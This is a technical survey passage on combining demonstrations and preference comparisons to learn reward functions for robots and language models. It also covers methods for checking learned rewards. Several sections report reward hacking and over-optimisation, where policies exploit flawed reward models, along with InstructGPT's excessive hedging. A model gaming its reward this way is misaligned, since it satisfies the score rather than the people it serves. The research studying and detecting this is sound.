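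A poor demonstration can still be useful as something to improve on. In a variant called Iterated Correction, Palan and colleagues show the person two new trajectories next to the original demonstration and ask for a ranking of all three. The winner replaces the demonstration in the next question, so there is always at least one sensible option. With a poor demonstration on the driving task, the robot learned more from 10 of these questions than from 25 ordinary ones. With a good demonstration, it learned about as much from 10 as from 20 ordinary ones. A full ranking also gives more information than a single choice. In their simulations, ranking three trajectories worked as well as picking the best of five.

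### The argument for asking for demonstrations first

The proof in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* relies on the robot choosing the comparisons but not the demonstrations. The person decides what to demonstrate without reacting to what the robot has learned, so a demonstration contains the same evidence whenever it arrives. But the robot can choose better comparisons if it already has the demonstration. For example, if the courier's operator has shown route C, the robot can skip questions about extreme values of λ.

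The proof that demonstrations should come first clearly holds for a single question. It is less certain for a series, because the robot picks one question at a time and the best next question doesn't always begin the best series. Simulations still support it. Across four tasks with 100 random rewards each, one demonstration followed by 15 questions consistently did better than the reverse order. The difference was small, so a project that already has comparisons has no reason to discard them.

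For someone who demonstrates unreliably, it may still be better to begin with comparisons, as Ghosal and colleagues found.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI used the same order to train InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps:

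1. Contractors wrote answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 examples.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. One ranking of four answers gives 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. The researchers fitted a reward model to these pairs.
3. Reinforcement learning trained the fine-tuned model on the reward model's scores, using about 31,000 prompts without human labels. A penalty discouraged it from moving far from the model of step 1.

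Rankings are an efficient way to collect pairs, but the pairs from one prompt overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all the prompts together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Processing all the pairs from a prompt at once prevented the overfitting.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. These figures measure the effect of the whole recipe. The effect of adding preferences is better measured against a model of the same size that had only gone through step 1, which InstructGPT beat 73% of the time.

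The second stage clearly helped, but the contractors' comparisons were added to the demonstrations, so the result doesn't show that comparisons were a better use of their time than more demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues also did not report a version trained on preferences alone, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the first stage contributed.

The model also hedged too much on simple questions. The researchers suspect this was partly because they had told the contractors who rated its answers to reward modesty about what one knows.

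InstructGPT's reading comprehension and translation from French got worse during reinforcement learning. Strengthening the penalty for moving away from the starting model lowered the learned reward and never fully restored the lost abilities. Mixing in further training on GPT-3's original training text worked better. It reduced the declines on every affected test without making contractors like the answers less, though the model still lagged behind GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests.

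### How language-model training has changed

In 2026, developers still usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but a single preference stage is no longer the standard second step. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a 2026 survey, describes SFT followed by one or more stages of training on preferences or rewards, which can include rewards from a verifier. It also notes that developers keep revising models after release. Many projects use direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train on preferences.

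Some developers have skipped SFT and gone straight to reinforcement learning. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) cites reasoning models trained this way. They started from strong pretrained models, which could already produce some good attempts that could be rewarded.

Other methods repeat the preference stage. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies a procedure that starts from an SFT model and, in each round, collects new preferences, fits a new reward model and optimises the policy again. The procedure collects fresh labels for the same reason as Ibarz and colleagues, but in larger batches.

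### How many demonstrations to collect

Raghavendra and colleagues compared ways to divide a language model's training data budget between demonstrations and preferences. They did over 1,000 training runs on summarisation, helpfulness, following instructions and school mathematics, with budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples and models of under 10 billion parameters. With fewer than 1,000 examples, spending the whole budget on demonstrations worked best. With more, spending most of it on preferences, often about three quarters, usually worked best. On three of the four tasks, a budget of 5,000 examples with a quarter spent on demonstrations did as well as a budget of 20,000 with three quarters spent on demonstrations.

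Skipping demonstrations entirely worked poorly, especially in mathematics. Before training, the model often replied with a single word or phrase, whereas the preferred answers worked through the problem in steps. DPO penalises a model for moving far from its starting behaviour, so the model learned the new style poorly even from 10,000 comparisons. Starting with demonstrations, using less than a tenth of the budget, fixed this and raised mathematics performance by 15–20%. Demonstrations mattered less where the model's style was already close to what people wanted.

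The exact split matters less than these results might suggest. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, tried five splits on similar tasks with models of up to 14 billion parameters. For most tasks, splits covering 55% to 75% of the possible range came within 10% of the best result. That tolerance is generous, since 72% accuracy would qualify when the best split gives 80%. With budgets of at least 5,000 examples, splits that worked on a small model usually worked on a larger one too, so a team can run a cheap pilot before committing its budget.

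Both studies mainly count examples and assume that a demonstration costs as much as a comparison. A project with expensive experts should repeat the pilot using its own prices for demonstrations and comparisons. For robots, the DemPref results suggest starting with one good demonstration and adding more only if people can give them reliably.

### When to switch

A team can test whether the policy is ready for comparisons by having people compare 50 pairs of the policy's attempts. If most pairs are ties or contain two useless attempts, the policy probably needs more demonstrations first.

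Fine-tuning on demonstrations should end when people stop seeing improvement in the model's answers, which may be after its predictions of held-out demonstrations start to get worse. When Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, these predictions started to get worse after one pass through the data, but they trained for 16 passes because the reward model's scores and people's ratings kept improving.

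With a simple reward, the robot can also decide when to stop asking questions. The rule in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* subtracts a penalty for the person's time from the information each question is expected to give, and the robot stops when the result is negative for every question. Someone has to decide how many minutes of a person's time one bit of information is worth. If the operator would spend at most five minutes to gain one bit, a half-minute question is worth asking only if it is expected to give at least 0.1 bits.

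### Noticing when the second stage erases the first

Training on preferences can make a language model gradually forget what it learned from demonstrations. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) report this forgetting in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, and prove that training on the two in sequence gives a worse trade-off between them than is possible.

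To notice forgetting, a team has to test for everything after every stage, not only what that stage taught. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) did this with two consecutive rounds of DPO, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. When harmlessness came second, the model's average margin in favour of the more helpful answer fell by 69%. In the opposite order, the margin for harmlessness fell by 24%. In both cases the model improved on the latest goal and still picked the right answer more often than chance on the earlier one, so it had forgotten only part of the first round.

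A policy that no longer behaves like the demonstrator has not necessarily forgotten anything, because the second stage is supposed to improve on the demonstrations. The tests therefore need to separate lost skills from better choices:

1. Before the second stage, save the policy and choose test cases for each skill that the demonstrations taught, including skills that the comparisons will rarely cover.
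2. During the second stage, run the current policy and the saved one on these cases at regular intervals.
3. Use a verifier where there is one. Otherwise, have people compare the two policies' attempts without knowing which is which.
4. Look at each skill separately, since a large gain in one can hide a loss in another.

If people prefer the saved policy on some skill, the team can add comparisons that cover that skill or keep some imitation in the second stage, as Ibarz and colleagues did. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists another option, averaging the model's parameters from before and after the preference stage. Teams can also train on both kinds of data at once, which Brown and colleagues compared with training in sequence.

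## Training one reward model on both kinds of data at once

When a team trains on demonstrations first and preferences second, the reward model usually learns from the preferences alone. Suppose the courier robot's operator demonstrates a route that avoids stairs, but the routes she later compares have no stairs. Nothing in those comparisons trains the robot to keep avoiding stairs. Brown and colleagues point out that a two-stage method can lose such information, or never use it if the policy explores too little while it trains on the demonstrations. It is also unclear where a ranking of the demonstrations or a recording of someone failing would fit into the two stages.

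### Turning demonstrations into comparisons

The simplest way to use both kinds of data is to convert the demonstrations into comparisons and fit an ordinary reward model to all the comparisons together. T-REX, which Daniel Brown, Wonjoon Goo and colleagues introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), converts ranked demonstrations by taking clips from them and labeling the clips from higher-ranked demonstrations as preferred.

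The learned reward can lead to better behaviour than any of the demonstrations. Suppose the courier's operator has a λ of 2.5, demonstrates routes A, B and E, and ranks B first. B is better than A only if λ is above 1, and better than E only if λ is below 3. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these two comparisons gives a λ of about 2.2, which makes C the best route. She didn't demonstrate C, but its total for her, counting close passes, is 18 minutes, compared with 18.5 for B.

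Without a ranking, the team can pair each demonstration with one of the policy's attempts and record the demonstration as better. Ibarz and colleagues labeled pairs this way automatically in Atari, and the DPO baseline in the tests of RARO used expert answers as the demonstrations. While the policy can barely do the task, nearly all these labels are right. Once it is as good as the demonstrator, about half of them are wrong, and if it improves further, most are. Like RARO's critic, the reward model can also learn any feature that separates demonstrations from attempts, whether or not it reflects quality.

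*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) paired demonstrations with random behaviour instead, and this worked better in its experiments than pairing them with other poor attempts. These labels stay correct however good the policy becomes, but the reward model probably learns little from them about the difference between a good attempt and a very good one.

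### Adding preferences to a classifier

Training a classifier like GAIL's on preferences as well is awkward because the classifier's scores depend on the current policy. Once the policy matches the expert, every action gets the same score, but a preferred clip should still score higher than a rejected one.

Taranovic, Kupcsik and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Imitation Learning with Preferences*, remove that dependence in a method called AILP. Their network estimates φ, the logarithm of the policy's probability of taking an action divided by the expert's. The reward for scoring clips is

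reward(action) = log π(action) − φ(action)

Suppose the expert waits for the van 88% of the time and the policy 40%. For waiting, log π is −0.92 and φ is log(0.40 / 0.88) = −0.79, so the reward, log π − φ, is −0.13. If the policy also waits 88% of the time, log π is −0.13 and φ is 0, so the reward is still −0.13. A comparison adds a penalty only if the preferred clip scores lower than the rejected one, so training doesn't force apart the scores of two clips of similar quality. The usual loss did force them apart, which made the method unstable when the researchers tried it.

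The AILP experiments used simulated robot arms, with a program in place of the human teacher. The table gives success rates for opening a window. The ranges cover runs with one to nine demonstrations. The imperfect demonstrations came from partly trained policies that usually failed.

| Comparisons per 5,000 steps of practice | No demonstrations | Expert demonstrations | Imperfect demonstrations |
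|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 55–88% | 7–30% |
| 1 | 8% | 70–88% | 58–95% |
| 20 | 98% | 82–98% | 87–100% |

Adding a few comparisons helped little when the demonstrations came from an expert, but it made imperfect demonstrations useful. With 20 comparisons per 5,000 steps, the arm could learn the task without any demonstrations.

### LEOPARD's partial orderings

Brown and colleagues' method, LEOPARD, treats all the human data as statements that some trajectories are better than others. A comparison puts one clip above another. Good demonstrations go above all of the policy's attempts, and failed demonstrations go below all of those attempts. If someone has ranked the demonstrations, LEOPARD adds that ranking too. Together these form a *partial ordering*, which leaves some pairs unranked, such as two attempts that nobody has compared.

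Each trajectory that ranks above something contributes one probability, calculated with the noisy-choice formula:

P(trajectory) = exp(β × r(trajectory)) / [exp(β × r(trajectory)) + sum of exp(β × r) over everything ranked below it]

LEOPARD multiplies these probabilities together and adjusts the reward model to make the product as large as possible.

Suppose there are three recordings of the junction, and β is 1. In the good demonstration the driver waits for the van, in the policy's attempt the van has to brake, and in the failed demonstration the car hits the van in a simulator. An untrained reward model scores all three at 0. The good demonstration has a 1/3 chance of being chosen from the three, and the attempt has a 1/2 chance of being chosen over the failure. The product of these probabilities is 1/6, so the loss is −ln(1/6), or about 1.79.

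Each training step follows the slope of the loss, changing each score by a multiple of the step size. The good demonstration's score rises by 0.67 times the step size, and the failure's falls by 0.83 times. The attempt's score falls by 0.33 times the step size because it ranks below the demonstration and rises by 0.50 times because it ranks above the failure, for a net rise of 0.17 times. If the scores of the demonstration, attempt and failure reach 4, 2 and 0, the two probabilities are 0.87 and 0.88, and the loss is 0.27.

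A loss below log 2, or about 0.69, guarantees that the reward model agrees with every ranking in the data. At that loss, the product of the probabilities is above 1/2, so each probability is also above 1/2. A trajectory can have a probability above 1/2 only if it scores higher than every trajectory ranked below it.

LEOPARD requires each demonstration to score higher than the policy's attempts. This avoids a failure that Brown and colleagues show can happen under the simpler requirement that the demonstrations outscore the attempts as a group. Suppose the policy stays parked, and there are two demonstrations, a hesitant drive and a better, confident one. A reward model could meet the group requirement by scoring the confident drive very high, even if it scored the hesitant drive below staying parked. If the policy has to learn to drive hesitantly before it can drive confidently, it will stay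 parked.

The method then alternates between collecting comparisons, fitting the reward model and training the policy, as in RLHF, but keeps the demonstrations in the reward model's training data throughout. An extra term penalises sudden changes in reward from one step to the next, which makes the reward easier for the policy to learn from.

LEOPARD also assumes that good demonstrations are better than the policy's future attempts, so its labels become wrong if the policy overtakes the demonstrator. Its assumption that attempts are better than failed demonstrations can be wrong from the start. In Cliff Walking, a task where the policy has to cross a grid without stepping off a cliff, early attempts could easily be as bad as the failed demonstrations. For that task, the researchers ranked good demonstrations above both attempts and failed demonstrations but didn't rank those two against each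 other.

### Tests on four simulated tasks

Brown and colleagues compared LEOPARD with AILP and with a two-stage method that runs inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and then RLHF. The tasks were Cliff Walking, landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander), and moving two simulated animals (Half Cheetah and Ant). Each method had two to four good demonstrations and 64 to 512 comparisons, all generated by programs. The table gives the average true reward over 16 runs, with the best of several settings for AILP and the two-stage method.

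| Task | LEOPARD | IRL, then RLHF | AILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 5,650 | 1,540 | 25 |
| Cliff Walking | 670 | 1 | −172 |
| Lunar Lander | −140 | −1,720 | −684 |
| Ant | 2,630 | −766 | 150 |

LEOPARD won by a wide margin on every task, but the comparison favoured it in some ways. It had a ranking of the demonstrations, which the other methods couldn't use. The researchers also based the amount of data on how much LEOPARD needed to perform moderately well. Their version of AILP used only its loss functions, without its initial exploration or its method of choosing comparisons. On Cliff Walking, they excluded some runs with extremely low rewards, including two of LEOPARD's 16.

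Other runs suggest that the preference stage may have hurt performance. IRL alone, with twice as many demonstrations and no comparisons, scored 849 on Cliff Walking and 1,780 on Ant, far above the two-stage method. This is consistent with the second stage erasing what the model learned in the first, although the two-stage method's smaller number of demonstrations may also explain part of the gap.

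### Which data to mix

Brown and colleagues also gave LEOPARD different mixtures of data. They replaced one demonstration with between 32 and 128 comparisons, depending on the task.

| Data | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Good demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Comparisons and good demonstrations | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
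| Good and failed demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| All three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

Good demonstrations alone did best on Lunar Lander and Ant, and good demonstrations with comparisons did best on Half Cheetah. On Cliff Walking, good and failed demonstrations without comparisons had the best final score in the paper's table, although according to the paper's discussion the full mixture did best. Many of the differences could be due to chance. The mixture of comparisons and good demonstrations came first or second on three tasks and third on the other, so it is a reasonable default.

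Replacing half of the good demonstrations with failures greatly reduced the score on Half Cheetah and Ant. An animal can fail to run in many ways, so a reward model probably learns little about running from a few examples of failure. Falling off the cliff, by contrast, is a specific mistake that a recording can show clearly. Failed demonstrations are therefore most promising for tasks with a few recognisable disasters, and a team should add them to its good demonstrations rather than replace any.

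Metz and colleagues tried a wider range of data on ten simulated tasks, also with simulated people. They trained separate reward models on about 10,000 examples each of ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, scores for typical situations, and comparisons of typical situations. Feedback on typical situations, which would be hard to collect from people, generally worked best, but demonstrations worked best on a swimming task.

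Adding noise to the feedback also affected the types differently. Rewards learned from ratings and comparisons lost much of their correlation with the true reward. Rewards learned from demonstrations had a lower correlation to begin with, but it fell less. A project with careless raters may therefore gain more from adding demonstrations than one with careful raters.

Metz and colleagues then averaged the six reward models. The average matched the best single feedback type on Half Cheetah, but on Walker2d it did no better than a typical single type. Giving less weight to uncertain models didn't fix this. Averaging finished reward models is easier than training one jointly, but a badly wrong model still affects the average, and the other types of feedback can't correct it during training.

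### Joint training for language models

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback*, developed a joint method for language models called AIHF. It looks for the reward r that maximises

w × [average of log π_r(expert answer)] + [average of log P(preferred answer over rejected answer)]

Here π_r is the policy that does best on r while staying close to a starting model, and w is the weight on the demonstrations. Setting w to 0 gives ordinary reward modelling followed by reinforcement learning.

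Finding the ideal policy for every candidate reward would take far too long, so AIHF alternates between short rounds of policy training and reward updates. Each update raises the scores of expert answers and lowers those of the policy's current answers, which in effect turns demonstrations into comparisons with the policy's attempts. The update also widens the score gap between preferred and rejected answers.

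Li and colleagues use a small example to show how this differs from RLHF. Suppose a prompt has two equally good answers, X and Y. Experts wrote each one 50 times, but in ten comparisons people chose X six times and Y four times. AIHF pools the data, so its policy gives X with probability (50 + 6) / 110, or 51%. RLHF gives the ten comparisons more weight than the hundred demonstrations. It starts with a policy that gives X half the time, then multiplies the odds of X by 6/4 to reflect the comparisons, and ends at 60%.

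RLHF can also exaggerate a preference that both kinds of data share. If X appears in 60% of the demonstrations and wins 60% of the comparisons, each source gives it odds of 1.5. RLHF multiplies these odds and produces X 69% of the time, while AIHF produces it 60% of the time. These figures assume that both methods make the same trade-off between reward and staying close to the starting model. Pooling the data also assumes that writing X and choosing X are equally reliable evidence, which may not be true of real people.

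In their language-model experiment, Li and colleagues used 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons to train policies with 160 million and 1 billion parameters. AIHF ended with higher scores than RLHF at both sizes. But the reward model that scored the results had also selected the demonstrations, which may have favoured the method that relied more on demonstrations. In a later version of the paper, *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (2024), they acknowledge that joint training may need much more computation.

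Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set out the mathematics in a tutorial, with a separate weight for each kind of data. They also measured how often reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter model gave the better of two answers the higher score:

| Training data for the reward model | Hard chat questions | Safety | Reasoning | Average, including ordinary chat |
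|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 56.6% | 63.7% | 69.2% | 71.2% |
| Comparisons and demonstrations | 55.4% | 64.0% | 76.8% | 72.6% |

Nearly all the improvement was in reasoning. The joint reward model also had more data, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from training on both kinds at once. AI models wrote the demonstrations and labelled the comparisons, and human data might give a different result.

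### Weighting a few demonstrations against many comparisons

A joint method has to weight each kind of data. Consider the courier operator with a λ of 1.5, who demonstrated route D three times instead of B because her remote control was clumsy. Suppose she then compares B with D 25 times and chooses B 22 times. The learner assumes β = 1 for all the data.

| How the learner weights the data | Inferred λ | Best route |
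|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 1.5 | B |
| Every demonstration and comparison counts once | 1.9 | B |
| Three demonstrations count as much as 25 comparisons | 2.6 | C |
| Demonstrations only | 3.7 | D |

An engineer can choose the third row by accident, because averaging the loss within each kind of data and adding the two averages looks neutral. Here, it makes each demonstration count as much as eight comparisons. With Li and colleagues' objective, setting w to the number of demonstrations divided by the number of comparisons makes every item count equally.

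LEOPARD also weights each kind of data by length, using the total number of steps in the trajectories that rank above at least one other. On Half Cheetah, four demonstrations of 1,000 steps count as 4,000 and 256 comparisons of 32-step clips count as 8,192, so the demonstrations get about a third of the weight. Taranovic and colleagues leave the weight for the engineer to set.

A sensible starting point is to count each independent judgement once, with separate β values for demonstrations and comparisons if the project has measured them. The three demonstrations of D shared a cause, so together they should count for little more than one. The team can then try a few weights, train a policy briefly with each, and have people compare the results. If all the policies behave alike, the exact weight isn't important.

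The weight matters most where the two kinds of data disagree. If the comparisons never involve stairs, even a lightly weighted demonstration can teach the robot to avoid them, because no comparison pushes the reward the other way.

### When demonstrations and comparisons conflict

When demonstrations and comparisons conflict, a joint reward model can hide the conflict by fitting a compromise, as it did with route C. To find conflicts, a team can fit one reward model to the demonstrations and another to the comparisons, then look for pairs of trajectories that the two models rank in opposite order. People should judge some of those pairs without knowing which trajectories are demonstrations.

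If raters prefer the policy's attempts to the demonstrations, the team should stop labelling the demonstrations as better, or lower the demonstrations' β if they were worse only because of the controls. If raters reject good demonstrations, they may need to see more of what happened.

Another option is to use demonstrations without ever labelling them as better. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that AILP's two losses can work against each other. Their own method, SPW, uses demonstrations only to estimate which steps of a clip mattered to the rater. For each step, it finds the distance d to the most similar step in a demonstration, then sets

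weight of a step = exp(−d / T) / [sum of exp(−d / T) over all the steps in the clip]

where T controls how strongly the weights favour similar steps. With T = 1, a three-step clip with distances of 0, 1 and 1 gets weights of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. SPW puts the weighted sum of the rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula and fits the reward model as usual.

With one demonstration and 100 comparisons, SPW had a higher success rate than all five comparison-only methods on six of eight simulated robot tasks. It closed a box 47% of the time, compared with 17% for the best of the others. But SPW gives little weight to steps unlike any in the demonstrations, and a crash may be such a step. If raters rejected a clip because of a crash, SPW could attribute the rejection to the ordinary driving before it.

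Demonstrations and comparisons can disagree even when both are accurate. For example, people may want a self-driving car to drive less aggressively than they do. The comparisons should then determine the reward for following distance, while the demonstrations can still teach the car how to steer, merge and park.

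## Checking the learned reward before relying on it

People judge one set of attempts, but a policy trained on the learned reward will produce different ones. A reward model can therefore fit nearly all the human data and still reward bad behaviour. The checks for this range from a quick calculation to a full training run, so it makes sense to start with the quickest.

### Why a good fit is not enough

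Suppose a language model gives a bad answer once in 1,000 tries, and the reward model gives those bad answers its top score. A single answer is bad 0.1% of the time. If the reward model picks the best of 1,000 answers, it picks a bad one whenever there is at least one among them, which has a probability of

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The problem barely shows up in the human data. Only about one random pair in 500 contains a bad answer, so a reward model that gets all those pairs wrong loses just 0.2 percentage points of accuracy.

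Reinforcement learning can make bad answers more common. If 0.1% of the starting model's answers are bad but the learned reward scores them 10 × c higher than the rest, where c is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the formula behind DPO predicts that 96% of answers will be bad after optimisation. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same shift, in which the reward model learns from the starting model's answers but its accuracy matters most on the answers that the optimised policy tends to produce.

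Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove that this problem is general. A low enough average error guarantees low regret, but how low the error must be depends on the data. For any fixed error above zero, some realistic data distributions allow a reward model with that error to produce a policy with high regret. This can happen because an average gives little weight to rare behaviour, which optimisation can make common. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point doesn't remove the problem. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives a bound that depends on the error on the training data and on a factor for how far the policy has moved from that data. In the best-of-1,000 example, bad answers become about 632 times as common.

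### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

The check that takes the least effort is to set aside some comparisons before training and count how often the reward model gives the preferred attempt the higher score. Attempts at the same prompt or task should all go on the same side of the split, or the test will partly measure memorization.

The result should be compared with the best achievable one. If each rater is right about 83% of the time, as Stiennon and colleagues' figures suggest, even a perfect reward model would match only about 83% of single answers. A result well below that is a good reason not to train a policy yet. A high result shows only that the reward model predicts choices between attempts like those it learned from. Policies trained on it can still fail, as some did with Tien and colleagues' accurate reward models.

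### How well benchmark scores predict the trained policy

Teams that use someone else's reward model often choose it by its score on a public benchmark. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested how well such a score predicts performance on other tasks. In most of their benchmark, a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. They then had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers on seven other sets of tasks. The models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose.

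The link was much weaker when Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 of the reward models. Reward models with very low scores tended to produce poor policies, but those scoring from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good ones. Some top scorers produced poor policies because their base model or training prompts differed from the policy's. The team therefore advises copying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe rather than using the model itself.

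The difference arises partly because choosing the best of several answers requires only the right order, while reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) proves that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still train a policy arbitrarily slowly if it gives the policy's likely answers almost the same score. In the paper's experiments, a perfectly accurate reward model with small gaps improved the policy more slowly than several less accurate ones. The spread of scores on the policy's own answers correlated at 0.83 with early improvement, and combining it with accuracy raised the correlation to 0.94. Longer training can still expose an inaccurate reward model's errors. The best reward model also varied from one policy to another, so no single ranking of reward models holds for every policy.

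A reward model that writes out its reasons before choosing can also choose correctly for bad reasons. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two such models whose scores differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. The policy trained with the first kept improving, while the policy trained with the second collapsed even though its learned reward kept rising. On one benchmark, the second reward model gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for the first. Across the reward models they tested, accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the trained policy. When a choice counted only if the reason was also sound, the correlation was 0.92 to 0.96. This test is promising, but the evidence comes from only a handful of reward models, and another AI model judged the reasons.

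Results from October 2026 also suggest that the most accurate judge may not train the best policy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained AI models to judge short stories. Judges that reasoned before choosing were more accurate on a fixed test, but judges that answered immediately produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. An earlier version of one reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%.

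The reference judge in these tests was a model that answered immediately, which may have favoured the policies trained by similar judges. A different AI judge preferred those policies in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to be conclusive. In one setting, 94% of the winning policy's stories opened with the same line, which a reader would notice at once.

Benchmarks closer to the intended use may predict the results of reinforcement learning somewhat better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.37 with those results, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two other benchmarks of personal preferences. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a reward model's vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more than its benchmark score. A team can use benchmarks to discard weak reward models, then briefly train its own policy with each remaining one and have people judge the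 results.

### Distance from a known reward

In a simulator or benchmark, the true reward may be known. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a distance that compares the learned reward with the true one without training a policy.

The method first removes temporary bonuses, like the courier robot's 5 points for entering the market square. It adjusts the reward for each step by adding the average reward for steps out of the new situation and subtracting the average for steps out of the old one. On entering the square, the 5 points are cancelled by the 5 that the robot will lose on leaving. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of steps:

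distance = √[(1 − ρ) / 2]

The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in scale or in such bonuses, and 1 for exact opposites. A correlation of 0.9 gives a distance of 0.22.

A small distance between two rewards limits regret, even in a changed environment, but that limit grows in proportion to a number K. If the best policy for either reward takes some step 1,000 times as often as that step appears in the chosen set, K is at least 1,000. The set therefore needs to cover everything a policy might plausibly do.

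Gleave and colleagues tested the distance in a simulated maze. Using simulated data, they learned one reward from comparisons and two from demonstrations with AIRL. They also wrote a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near a remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. They trained new policies on each reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. Higher true rewards (closer to zero) are better.

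| Reward | Distance, random steps | Distance, random and expert steps | New policy, same maze | New policy, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| From comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| From demonstrations, without actions | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| From demonstrations, with actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

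Small distances corresponded to good policies for every reward except Mirage. Random steps seldom reached the remote spot, so measuring with them made Mirage seem better than the reward learned from comparisons. Adding an expert's steps revealed the problem, because the expert got around the wall and the random steps that followed strayed from the goal.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that the first stage of EPIC evaluates the learned reward on steps unlike its training data, where its values can be inaccurate. Metz and colleagues also found that a reward's correlation with the true reward was only weakly related to the policy's performance. The EPIC distance is most useful for testing a method in simulation before collecting human data for the real task.

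### Fresh labels on the policy's own attempts

For a real task, people have to judge what the optimised policy produces. They should see many of its highest-scoring attempts, without the scores. In the example where one answer in 1,000 is bad, reading 1,000 random answers would reveal about one bad answer. If people instead read 20 answers, each the highest-scoring from a separate batch of 1,000, about 13 would be bad.

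The fresh labels also give a more relevant measure of accuracy. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, a reward model trained on answers from a public dataset correctly ranked 76% of answer pairs from that dataset, but only 59% of pairs written by the policy. A reward model trained on the policy's own answers correctly ranked 63% of the dataset pairs and 66% of the policy's pairs. Reward models that did well only on the dataset tended to cause reward hacking.

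If people find no serious fault in 300 randomly chosen attempts, the true rate is probably below 1%. This estimate doesn't cover faults that raters can't see or don't have time to find, so the sample should include some pairs with known answers.

### Training a new policy from scratch

A policy trained alongside the reward model can behave well even if the finished reward is poor. In the maze, the policies that AIRL trained together with its rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, close to the best possible, but new policies trained on the same rewards failed. One of those rewards used the restriction that had helped Fu and colleagues' rewards transfer, so a method's earlier success doesn't remove the need to test each new reward. Ibarz and colleagues' frozen Atari reward models failed in a similar way.

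In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) used simulated comparisons to study why a learned reward can fail to train new policies. On Half Cheetah, they varied how long the policy trained between batches of comparisons, keeping the number of comparisons the same. Longer training improved that policy but made the reward worse at training new ones, probably because most comparisons were then between two good attempts and the reward model learned little about how to get from bad behaviour to good.

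In a small two-room world, every new policy trained on the average of five reward models did at least as well as the original policy, while almost half of those trained on a single reward model did substantially worse. Averaging made no difference to the original policy, so only retraining could reveal the benefit. McKinney and colleagues warn that these remedies may not work at a larger scale.

A team that plans to train policies for longer than it did while learning the reward should also test the reward with longer training runs. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), new policies were nearly optimal in simulations of traffic control, blood glucose monitoring and a pandemic, but performance on the glucose task got worse when training ran much longer than it had during reward learning.

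If a new policy behaves badly but scores high on the learned reward, the reward is wrong. If it scores low, training may have failed to optimise a good reward, so the team should try other random starting points or settings before concluding that the reward is wrong.

### Trying the reward in a changed environment

Suppose the courier's operator wants parcels left at the front door, or at the side door if the front is unavailable, and never in the road. A robot that ranks the road above the side door will deliver correctly until someone locks the front door, so no test with the front door open can reveal the mistake.

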